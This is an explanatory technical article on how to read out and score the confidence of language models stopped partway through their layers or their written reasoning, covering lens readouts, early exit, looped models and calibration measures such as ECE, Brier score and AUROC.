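# Calibrated intermediate confidence in language models when computation is stopped early

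## What does it mean to stop a language model partway?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment. Software then picks a fragment, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. Each run is a long sequence of arithmetic steps, and a model that writes out its reasoning may need thousands of runs to reach an answer. Truncation means stopping this computation before its normal end. The model's answer at that point is a partial answer, and its answer when it runs to completion is its final output.

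Engineers stop a language model early to save time and electricity. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, do it to find out when the answer forms. Both need to know how much to trust the early answer. The obvious measure is the probability the model assigns to it, but it is unclear how reliable that probability is partway through, because developers usually train a model only on its final output.

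### From tokens to probabilities

Researchers call the fragments tokens. A token is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers.

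Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that Kaplan (2026) tests in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, has 28 layers and a vector of 1,536 numbers. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest standing, so the vector works as a running total. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. For layer 14:

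h₁₄ = h₁₃ + attention₁₄ + MLP₁₄

Here h₁₃ is the stream as layer 14 receives it. The attention part brings in information only from earlier positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) associate it with transforming features and retrieving facts in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

The vector becomes a prediction only after layer 28. The unembedding step multiplies it by a large matrix, which gives one score for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In Kaplan's 28-layer model, the matrix multiplication takes about as much computation as five layers.

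The model produces one token per run, then runs again on the lengthened text to produce the next. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps a key-value cache of what each layer computed for earlier tokens. Attention in each layer reads that layer's part of the cache when the model processes later tokens.

Running token by token also gives a model a way to spend more computation on hard questions. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary text, and then its answer. Every written token becomes input for the next run, so a result worked out on one line is available on the next. These traces get long. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, takes more than six minutes on average over a problem from the programming test LiveCodeBench, according to Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*

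### Three places to cut

Suppose we ask a model which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Mercury or (D) Venus. The model's final output is a letter (the correct one is C), and the probabilities it assigns to the four letters serve as its confidence.

Stopping a 28-layer language model after layer 14 leaves a vector of 1,536 numbers. This vector is not yet an answer, because the step that produces words, called the unembedding, comes after layer 28 and is trained to work on that layer's output. Getting an answer early therefore requires a readout, which is any method that turns the intermediate vector into an answer with probabilities. The simplest readout is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to the output of layer 14. Other readouts require some additional training.

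The partial answer therefore depends on the readout as well as on the model. In Kaplan's figures for layer 12 of a 24-layer model writing code, a readout fitted on prose gave an acceptable next token 16.5% of the time, while one fitted on code did so 62.2% of the time. A token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's own likely choices. A poor partial answer can thus mean that the information is missing, or only that the readout cannot extract it.

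For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found that the winning option can be identified by its content shortly after the model has processed the last option, but its letter emerges later, close to the point of output. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) had found that a few late layers, which differ between models, promote the letter. A readout of only the letters at layer 14 could therefore give near-even odds for A, B, C and D even when the model's state already favours Mercury.

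A looped language model has more natural stopping points, because it sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times and a researcher can stop it between passes. If B is the block and H₀ is the token vectors at the start, the model computes H₁ = B(H₀), H₂ = B(H₁) and so on. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, note that a block of L layers run U times is as deep as a model with L × U layers but has only the parameters of L layers. In Ouro, an openly available family of looped models, U is 4, and the developers trained the models to predict the next token after every pass, so the ordinary output step also serves as the readout.

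*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro scores 41.2% on MMLU after one pass, 60.4% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four. MMLU is a broad test of four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%. If the planet question is typical of the test, the model has done most of what it can with it by the second pass. Whether a model can be stopped early also depends on its training. Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a looped model that normally makes two passes and has no provision for stopping early, produced degenerate text and scored zero when Mishra and colleagues stopped it after one.

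The remaining place to stop a model is partway through its written reasoning. Given the planet question, a reasoning model might start listing orbital periods. If a researcher interrupts it after Earth and Mars, before it reaches Mercury, it can still answer. In forced answering, the researcher inserts a marker that closes the reasoning and, if needed, the start of an answer in a fixed format. The model then runs the shortened text through all its layers and produces a letter as usual, so the researcher doesn't have to build a readout.

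Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict the letter the model will eventually choose. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on lettered questions. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe predicted the final letter correctly 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. By the end, its accuracy was 91.5%. The experiment was an attempt to reproduce reports that answers can be decoded much earlier in larger models. It tested only one fairly small model, with a probe that used 64 tokens at a time, so the low early figure may not apply to larger models. A probe like this estimates what the model will answer later, whereas forced answering gets the answer it would produce now.

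These two ways of stopping early also save very different amounts of computation. In a 28-layer model, stopping at layer 14 skips 14 layers of computation for the answer token. If the model instead stops a 1,000-token chain of thought after 250 tokens, it skips 750 passes through all 28 layers, or 21,000 layers in total.

### Reading a state and stopping there

In a logit lens experiment, the model normally runs through all 28 layers, and the researcher inspects a copy of the state at layer 14. Lincroft and colleagues class the method as observation and warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. Actually stopping the model at layer 14 means skipping layers 15 to 28 and outputting the token from layer 14. Engineers call this early exit when a rule triggers it.

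For the planet question, stopping at layer 14 gives the same result as reading layer 14 during a full run. Layer 14 draws only on the layers beneath it, at its own position and at earlier ones, so its state is identical whether or not layer 15 runs, and the answer is a single letter. In longer answers, the two can differ from the second token onward. A token that exits early becomes part of the text, and if it is wrong, everything after it builds on the mistake. The upper layers also never processed that token, so their cache has no entry for it when a later token runs all the way to layer 28. *River-LLM* (2026) calls this problem "KV Cache Absence" and lists the usual repairs. Some systems compute the missing layers later, while others copy the exit-layer state upwards or hide the affected token from the upper layers. Computing the missing layers gives up part of the saved computation, and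 the other repairs leave later tokens with a context that the full model would never have had.

Mishra and colleagues point out that Ouro's published code runs all four passes even for a token that has "exited" after two, because later tokens may need the cache entries from the deeper passes. This prevents gaps in the cache, but the early exit only reads out an intermediate result and saves no computation.

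Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, give figures for both cases, using a fine-tuned version of the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro. For the reading case, they replayed the full model's solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and checked at each position whether a run with fewer passes had the same top choice. The top choices matched at 89.8% of positions after one pass, 95.4% after two and 98.2% after three. Even infrequent mismatches add up over a long solution. If they fell independently, a model that agrees 95.4% of the time would reproduce 100 tokens in a row less than 1% of the time.

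Many mismatches are harmless, such as a different word for the same step, but some are not. When the two-pass model wrote its own solutions, it got 74.9% of the problems right. Jin and colleagues also ran the same model using the last two passes for each new token instead of the first two, with a cache kept at full four-pass depth. That version got 85.3% right. It also predicted each token with two passes, but it used more computation overall because it had to fill in that token's four-pass cache before moving to the next.

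In Kaplan's starker result, three models each solved all 60 arithmetic word problems when run in full, but only 10 to 28 under early exit, even in the configuration that scored highest on token-by-token fidelity to the full model. Presumably most tokens in a worked sum are easy connecting words and a few are digits, and one wrong digit is enough to make the answer wrong. Agreement figures from readings are good evidence about one-token answers, but determining how well the truncated model does on longer answers requires running it without the later layers.

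Cutting the reasoning short raises a milder version of the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues cut at fractions of the full trace, from 10% to 90%, so they first let the model finish, then replay the opening part and force an answer. The later reasoning is absent, but the model may go on reasoning inside the answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. After early cuts on hard problems, this made some answers as much as ten times their normal length. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning often appeared in code comments. Such an answer uses more computation than the position of the cut suggests. One advantage of multiple choice is that limiting the answer to a single letter largely prevents this.

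### The anytime ideal

The standard for judging a truncated model is much older than language models. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagined a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but objects arrive at irregular intervals and the belt may speed up. The robot therefore needs what they called an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment, returns an answer whenever it is stopped, and gives answers that improve in a well-behaved way over time. They contrasted it with procedures that produce nothing useful until a fixed time, when their full value becomes available.

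An ordinary transformer produces no output before its last layer, but a readout makes an answer available at every layer. Whether those answers improve steadily has to be tested by experiment. Within its trained range, Ouro improves with each pass. On MMLU the second, third and fourth passes add 19.2, 6.3 and 0.7 points, a pattern of diminishing returns that Dean and Boddy analysed. Beyond that range its accuracy falls, to 64.5% after eight passes. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models behave "almost like anytime models" when forced to stop. Stopping them later generally gives better answers, though on some coding tasks models interrupted late scored slightly higher than those left to finish.

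Dean and Boddy's definition covers the quality of the answers, but not whether anyone can tell how good the current one is. The robot's operator would want to know, because a classification that is likely to be wrong is a reason to wait if the object still has some way to travel. Calibrated confidence would provide this information. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model could improve with every pass and still be badly calibrated throughout, for instance if it gave 99% confidence to its first-pass answers when only 41% of them were correct.

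## How is a partial answer, and the confidence attached to it, scored?

Suppose a language model has run 14 of its 28 layers on the planet question, and a readout gives Mercury a probability of 80%. That figure could be the probability that Mercury is correct, that the model will still give Mercury as its answer after layer 28, or that its final answer will be correct, whichever planet that is. Partway through, all three are uncertain, and each needs its own test. Once the model has finished, its answer is fixed and only the correctness of that answer is uncertain.

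### Three targets for one number

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 partial answers, each with 80% confidence, and then lets the model finish each question. The final output matches the partial answer 800 times, but according to an answer key, only 650 of the partial answers are correct. The confidence is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of the model's final output, but 15 percentage points too high as an estimate of whether the partial answers are correct.

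Both can be true because a model can keep a wrong answer to the end. The two counts don't determine how often the final output is correct. Suppose that 620 of the 800 unchanged answers are correct, and that of the 200 that change, 30 go from right to wrong, 110 from wrong to right, and 60 from one wrong option to another. The final output is then correct 620 + 110 = 730 times.

| Event that the 80% might forecast | What the test requires | Count out of 1,000 | Error in the forecast |
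|---|---|---|---|
| The partial answer is correct | An answer key | 650 | 15 points too high |
| The partial answer matches the final output | A completed run | 800 | None |
| The final output is correct | An answer key and a completed run | 730 | 7 points too high |

Relabelling the confidence can't correct every row at once. If the researcher reports 65% instead of 80%, the confidence equals how often the partial answer is correct but is 15 points below how often it matches the final output. The conflict is sharpest when the remaining layers never change the answer, because confidence in a match should then be 100% even if the model gets half the questions wrong.

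In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) define two risks for early-exit networks, which can produce an answer at several depths. The performance gap risk is the early answer's average loss against the true labels minus the full model's. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the gap in the example is 0.35 − 0.27 = 0.08. The consistency risk, which is 0.20 in the example, uses the full model's answers in place of the true labels, so engineers can measure it on unlabelled questions. Jazbec and colleagues acknowledge that neither risk tracks absolute accuracy, so a model that gave the same wrong answer at every depth would score zero on both.

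If a model wrongly answers Venus at layer 14 and at every later layer, its confidence at layer 14 should be low as a forecast that the answer is correct, but high as a forecast that it matches the final layer's answer. A rule that stops only when the answer is probably correct would run all the remaining layers without changing the answer. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, call such inputs "futile".

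The same distinctions apply to written reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) divides 231 reasoning traces on arithmetic problems at natural boundaries, such as sentences and calculation steps, and asks for an answer at each one. It records whether that answer is correct and whether it stays correct at every later boundary. Staying correct is stricter than matching a correct final output, since an early answer of 42 that changes to 45 and then back to 42 matches the final output but was not stable. The experiment also excludes responses that continue calculating instead of answering, which deals with the reasoning leakage that Wu and colleagues found.

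Forecasting whether the model will be right at the end requires a different prompt. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) gives a model an unfinished chain of thought and asks how likely its final answer is to pass a strict checker. A chain that has covered only Earth and Mars doesn't contain a correct answer yet, but it may still deserve a high probability. If the software picks tokens at random, testing the forecast takes more than one completed run, because two continuations from the same cut can end differently. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains separate confidences before and after thinking, and uses the share of correct answers over repeated runs as the target for the earlier one.

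### Expected calibration error

Real confidences vary, so researchers group similar ones together. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n answers into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence, and acc(Bₘ) is the share that succeeded. Success can mean any of the three events above, so an ECE is hard to interpret unless the event is named. The 1,000 answers in the example all fall into one bin. Their ECE is 0.15 against the answer key, 0 against the final output and 0.07 for eventual correctness. Because the formula takes absolute values, an ECE of 0.15 could also come from a model that is 15 points underconfident.

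ECE judges confidence over groups of answers, even though each question has a definite answer. Kubaty and colleagues consider a stricter standard, under which each exit must give the true probability for every individual input. They prove that if all exits met this standard, they would all be identical and the later ones would be pointless. On the planet question, every layer would have to put 100% on Mercury. A model that gains anything from further computation must therefore fall short of this standard at some of its exits, but its early answers can still be calibrated in the weaker sense that ECE tests.

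Most of the problems with ECE come from how it bins answers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,000 MMLU questions. The same answers and ratings gave an ECE of 0.082 with 10 bins of equal width, 0.095 with 15, and 0.102 with 20, but 0.051 with 10 bins holding equal numbers of answers. Three confidence values made up 83% of the ratings, so moving a bin boundary past one of them could shift hundreds of answers into a different bin.

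*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. Suppose the bin from 80% to 90% holds 100 answers at 81% confidence, of which 91 are right, and 100 at 89%, of which 79 are right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 10 points. Pooling an overconfident layer with an underconfident one can have the same effect, which is a good reason to compute ECE separately at each truncation point.

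Narrower bins would expose the cancellation, but they hold fewer answers, so some gaps appear by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers at 80%, the observed accuracy will miss 80% by about 6 points on average. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) describes this tradeoff in medical classifiers, where few bins can hide local errors and many bins make the estimate noisy. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a compromise called ECESweep, which adds bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

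Better binning can improve an ECE estimate only up to a limit. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates an impossibility result for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. Without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, any method of estimating this version from data will in some cases be off, on average, by at least c(1 − c)/2, where c is a confidence level with a continuous range of possible confidences around it. This bound is 0.125 at c = 0.5, and collecting more answers does not reduce it.

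The alternative that Chatterjee and Barber propose, rankECE, has no bins. Write pᵢ for the confidence of answer i and yᵢ for its outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After sorting the answers by confidence, the researcher multiplies each answer's error by its neighbour's:

rankECE = (1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Neighbouring answers have nearly the same confidence. If that confidence is accurate, the positive and negative products of their errors cancel out over many answers. If it is too high, the errors tend to have the same sign, so their products tend to be positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared ECE, and with four or more answers its average is zero only under perfect calibration. It can still be far too low if accuracy varies sharply between adjacent confidence levels, though that seems unlikely for most models.

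ECE also usually measures calibration only for the chosen option. A layer that gives Mercury 80% might put the other 20% on Venus or spread it over three planets, and the ECE would be the same. This matters when someone uses the whole distribution, for instance to rule out Earth.

### Calibrated but useless

Suppose a readout at layer 3 gives each option 25% on every four-option question, and software breaks the tie at random. The chosen option is right a quarter of the time, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the user can't use it to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for both. A meaningful partial answer needs confidence that is calibrated and also tends to be higher when the answer is right.

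The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. An answer at 80% confidence adds 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. To see where the score comes from, group the answers by confidence. Let group k hold a share wₖ of them, with confidence pₖ and success rate qₖ, and let ȳ be the success rate overall. The average squared error within the group is

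qₖ(pₖ − 1)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

The first term on the right is the group's calibration error. The other is the spread that remains because some answers at that confidence succeed and others fail. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) averages this over the groups and rearranges it into a standard three-part split:

Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

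The first sum is calibration error, which should be small. The second sum, which is subtracted, is resolution. It measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and it should be large. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how often the model succeeds.

For the 1,000 answers scored against the key, calibration error is 0.15² = 0.0225, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so the Brier score is 0.0225 − 0 + 0.2275 = 0.25. Suppose another readout gets the same number right but assigns 90% confidence to 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 40% to the other 500, of which 200 are right. Its calibration error is 0 and its resolution is 0.0625, so its Brier score is 0 − 0.0625 + 0.2275 = 0.165.

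| Confidence given | Accuracy | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 65% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 90% on half, 40% on half | 65% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.165 | 0.77 |
| 25% on every answer | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

The Brier column can mislead anyone comparing layers, because this form of the score covers only the forecast of whether the answer is right, not the quality of the answer. The readout that guesses at random scores 0.188, better than the 0.250 of the overconfident readout that is right 65% of the time, because failure is easy to predict when a model usually fails. Jazbec and colleagues instead sum the squared errors over all the options. By that measure, the random guesser scores 0.75 and the overconfident readout scores about 0.57 if it spreads its remaining 20% evenly over the other options, so the more accurate readout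 scores better.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution does not depend on whether confidence is higher for right answers or wrong ones. A readout that gave 0% to every right answer and 100% to every wrong one would have the highest possible resolution, and only the calibration term would show the inversion.

AUROC, the remaining column in the table, does take direction into account. The name stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but it has a simpler meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

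AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ · P(p_right = p_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 means that confidence ranks them no better than chance, and 0 means that the order is fully reversed. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would make calibrated confidences too low but leave AUROC unchanged.

We can measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones even when the score is not a probability. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models rate their own answers from 1 to 10 on several scales, across 38 tasks. Ratings of effort or ability often separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of confidence did.

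Trained models can also report near-constant confidence. On a set of mathematics problems, Finlay and colleagues found that one 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.023, close to perfect, but an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance. The model was 82.8% accurate, and its Brier score was 0.143, only 0.001 above the score it would have received for reporting 82.8% confidence on every problem. Another version of the model had almost the same ECE, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797, so ECE alone would not have shown the difference between them.

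Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a readout's 80% answers are right 65% of the time, a researcher with labelled examples can relabel them as 65%. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a similar correction with a single temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before softmax, chosen to minimise ECE on a separate set of questions. Relabelling confidence levels without changing their order cannot improve AUROC, so fixing a readout with no discrimination requires better information about which answers are right.

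### Distance from the final distribution

To compare all of a layer's probabilities with the final ones, interpretability researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p_final is the final distribution and p_layer is the readout at some earlier layer, then

KL(p_final ‖ p_layer) = Σᵥ p_final(v) · log₂[p_final(v) / p_layer(v)]

The sum runs over the possible tokens v. The result is in bits and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the final output gives Mercury 90%, Venus 6%, and Earth and Mars 2% each. A layer that gives each of these planets 25% is 1.39 bits away, while one that gives Mercury 60%, Venus 30%, and the others 5% each is 0.33 bits away. The divergence grows very large when a layer gives almost no probability to a token that has a high probability in the final output.

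KL divergence measures how far a layer's probabilities are from the final output's, without reference to the correct answer. If the final output puts 90% on Venus and a layer has exactly the same probabilities, the layer gets a perfect score of zero whether or not Venus is correct. Researchers train the tuned lens, a logit lens with a small learned correction for each layer, to minimise this divergence, so its training rewards matching the final output even when that output is wrong.

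A layer's prediction can have a low KL divergence from the final output and still rank a different answer first. If the final output gives Mercury 51% and Venus 49%, and the layer gives Mercury 49% and Venus 51%, the divergence is only about 0.001 bits. KL divergence therefore works best alongside a count of how often the top choices agree.

### Which tokens count as answers?

A model can begin a correct reply to an open question with "Mercury", "The", "It" or many other tokens, so its probability for the right answer is spread over different wordings. The scorer has to decide which wordings count as correct. Multiple-choice tests avoid most of this problem because each option has its own letter.

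The model still assigns probabilities to its whole vocabulary. Suppose a partial state gives 12% to C, 4% to A, 2% each to B and D, 50% to "The", and 30% to other tokens. Over the whole vocabulary, the top choice is "The", and C has a confidence of 12%. Restricted scoring keeps only the four letters and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which makes C the top choice at 12/20, or 60%. If C is correct, restricted scoring counts this state as a correct answer with 60% confidence, while whole-vocabulary scoring counts it as no answer.

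Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared two measures of confidence in finished models, the raw probability of the predicted label and its rescaled probability, across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Switching between them shifted the ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model classifying the sentiment of sentences, the ECE fell from 0.891 to 0.066 with no change to the model. Many papers report both quantities under the same name.

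Accuracy can shift as much depending on how the answer is extracted from the response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering but scored only the first character of each response. Average accuracy was 14.2%, compared with 79.6% for prompts that asked for no reasoning. When they appended "Final answer:" to the same responses and allowed only a letter to follow, average accuracy was 80.8%.

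The choice between scoring over the full vocabulary and scoring over only the answer letters probably matters more at intermediate layers than at the final one. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, had three models label news articles as real or fake by answering A or B. At the final layer, the two methods gave ECEs within about 0.05 of each other. In the middle layers, they report, the top token is often an ordinary word. Full-vocabulary accuracy therefore stayed near zero until roughly layer 22 of 32, although guessing between the two letters would be right about half the time. Accuracy this low shows that the readout is not yet producing letters, but it is little evidence of whether the layer favours the correct one. Such a layer can also appear well calibrated, since one that gives its top word a probability of 4% and is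 always wrong has an ECE of only 0.04.

Restricted scoring has the opposite weakness, since it always yields an answer, even when the model is not close to giving one. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% on MMLU when they compared only the probabilities of the option letters at the start of its response, and 72.1% after they inserted a phrase ending in "my answer is:". Without the phrase, the model was probably about to start a sentence, and the small probabilities left for the letters were a poor guide to its eventual choice. Even when a letter is the most probable first token, it may not be the model's answer, as with the "A" in a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C".

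Smaller decisions also affect the score, such as which token to read for each option. Many models have separate tokens for "C" and for "C" with a space in front, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two readings in 15 models. For partial answers, the most useful safeguard is to report the total probability on the option letters beside the restricted confidence. In the example above, that total was 20%. A state with only 0.2% on the letters could give C the same 60%, but that figure would deserve much less trust.

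## What does a model seem to predict when its layers are cut short?

If a 28-layer model stops after layer 14 on the planet question, every readout has to substitute something for the 14 missing layers, and the choice of substitute can greatly change the result. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models*, tested one 32-layer model on the ARC science questions. Its answers first beat the baseline at layer 14 with their own readout, but only at layer 21 with the logit lens.

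### What stands in for the missing layers

Each layer adds to the running vector, so the full model's scores for the next token are

scores = norm(h₁₄ + F₁₅ + F₁₆ + … + F₂₈) · W

Here F₁₅ is whatever layer 15 adds, norm rescales the vector to a standard size, and W is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, drops all the later additions:

logit lens: scores = norm(h₁₄) · W

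For a one-token answer, this is exactly equivalent to deleting the model's last 14 layers. The method requires no training, so it can't add knowledge from outside the model. But it assumes that layer 14 already stores information in the format the output step uses, and that the later layers add nothing systematic.

These assumptions hold fairly well for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and badly for several others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured some tokens over others regardless of context. At most layers, its average distribution over the vocabulary differed from the final output's by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average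 outputs of a 160-million-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. A bias this large makes much of the change from layer to layer predictable, and that part can't be a response to new evidence about the question.

The tuned lens corrects for both problems:

tuned lens: scores = norm(A₁₄h₁₄ + b₁₄) · W

The vector b₁₄ represents what the later layers add on average. The matrix A₁₄, which has 1,536 × 1,536 entries in our example model, converts layer 14's format into layer 28's. To fit them, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model, run it on ordinary text, and adjust A₁₄ and b₁₄ to minimise the KL divergence from the final output. The method assumes that the same linear conversion can adequately replace the remaining layers for every input.

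SimLens, the readout that Ma and colleagues propose, keeps the missing layers but gives them much less to process. It takes the layer-14 states of just two tokens, the start marker that opens the input (s) and a candidate answer such as an option letter (a), and sends them on alone:

(s₂₈, a₂₈) = layers 15 to 28 applied to (s₁₄, a₁₄)

The usual output step turns a₂₈ into probabilities, and SimLens picks the highest-scoring option. SimLens needs no training, but it requires a fixed list of one-token answers. Because it drops the rest of the text, it assumes that these two states already contain whatever the upper layers need from the question.

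On ARC, SimLens reached the full model's accuracy by layer 18, and the logit lens stayed below SimLens until layer 28. Across two models and three datasets, SimLens averaged 68% at its best layers, compared with 25% for ordinary decoding at the same layers. That comparison favors SimLens because the layers are the ones where it did best. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, ordinary decoding scored 0.0% at the chosen layer of LLaMA-7B, presumably because it was not yet producing "yes" or "no" at all. At its own best layer on BoolQ, the logit lens scored 83.9%, compared with 84.9% for SimLens.

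SimLens also measures something different from the other readouts. Its accuracy shows what the model can make of an intermediate state with little further input, not whether the state already contained the answer. For example, if layer 20 supplies the fact that Mercury has the shortest orbit, SimLens can still get "Mercury" from a layer-14 state, because that state passes through layer 20 before the output.

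Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces the missing layers with their average effect. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, and each entry in this one gives the rate at which a number in the final vector changes with a number in the layer-14 vector. Gurnee and colleagues average the table over 1,000 prompts, over positions t in the text, and over the effects on the same position and all later ones:

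J₁₄ = average of ∂h₂₈(t′) / ∂h₁₄(t), for t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens: scores = norm(J₁₄h₁₄) · W

If J₁₄ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. The method assumes that slopes measured for tiny changes hold for the whole vector, and that an average over many contexts is informative about the current one. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives when this average is close to the best possible linear readout, and how nonlinearity in the later layers makes the two differ.

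Because t′ includes later positions, a word that ranks high in the Jacobian lens is one that the state tends to make the model write now or later, and it may not be the word the model would write if stopped. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers, "seven" at later ones, and "edly", the fragment the model wrote next, in the last few. Treating "seven" as the model's partial answer would therefore have mispredicted its next output, even though seven is the correct result of the calculation.

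The readouts' match with the next token is near zero in the early layers, climbs slowly through the middle, and jumps only in the last few. The early readouts are mostly noise, which could mean either that those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or that the lens fails there. The lens causes some of the noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a modified lens that produces far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers and finds some concepts that the original never shows. But an experiment with ambiguous inputs, which doesn't rely on the lens, also found a change at about the depth where the readouts become coherent.

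### From frequent words to specific ones

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) gives layer-by-layer accuracies for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. A prediction counts as right if the top token is the one that comes next in the text. The test used 204,800 tokens from Wikipedia articles.

| Layer (numbered from 0) | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Before any layer | 0.7% | 3.5% |
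| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The two lenses agree at layer 11 because no layers are missing there. At every earlier layer the tuned lens is ahead, by as much as 8.2 points at layer 6. Both improve slowly in the lower layers and faster from layer 7 to layer 9. The model needs almost no layers to predict some tokens. It ranks "Lincoln" first after "Abraham" at layer 0, but it doesn't rank "second", as the unit in the speed of light, first until layer 11.

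Balogh also records the layer at which each correct token first becomes the top prediction under the tuned lens. About 47% of tokens are the top prediction at some layer, but only 39% are at the end, so at least 8% are predicted correctly at an earlier layer but not at the end. Some of these are probably luck, since 13 successive predictions have more chances to hit the right token than one.

The size of the gap between lenses varies by model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports middle-layer accuracies of 5% to 8% without a learned lens and 30% to 36% with one. In a prompt built on "the best of times", the computation that produces "worst" appeared at layers 9 to 11 under the logit lens, but from layer 3 under the tuned lens. Someone using only the logit lens would have placed its start six layers later.

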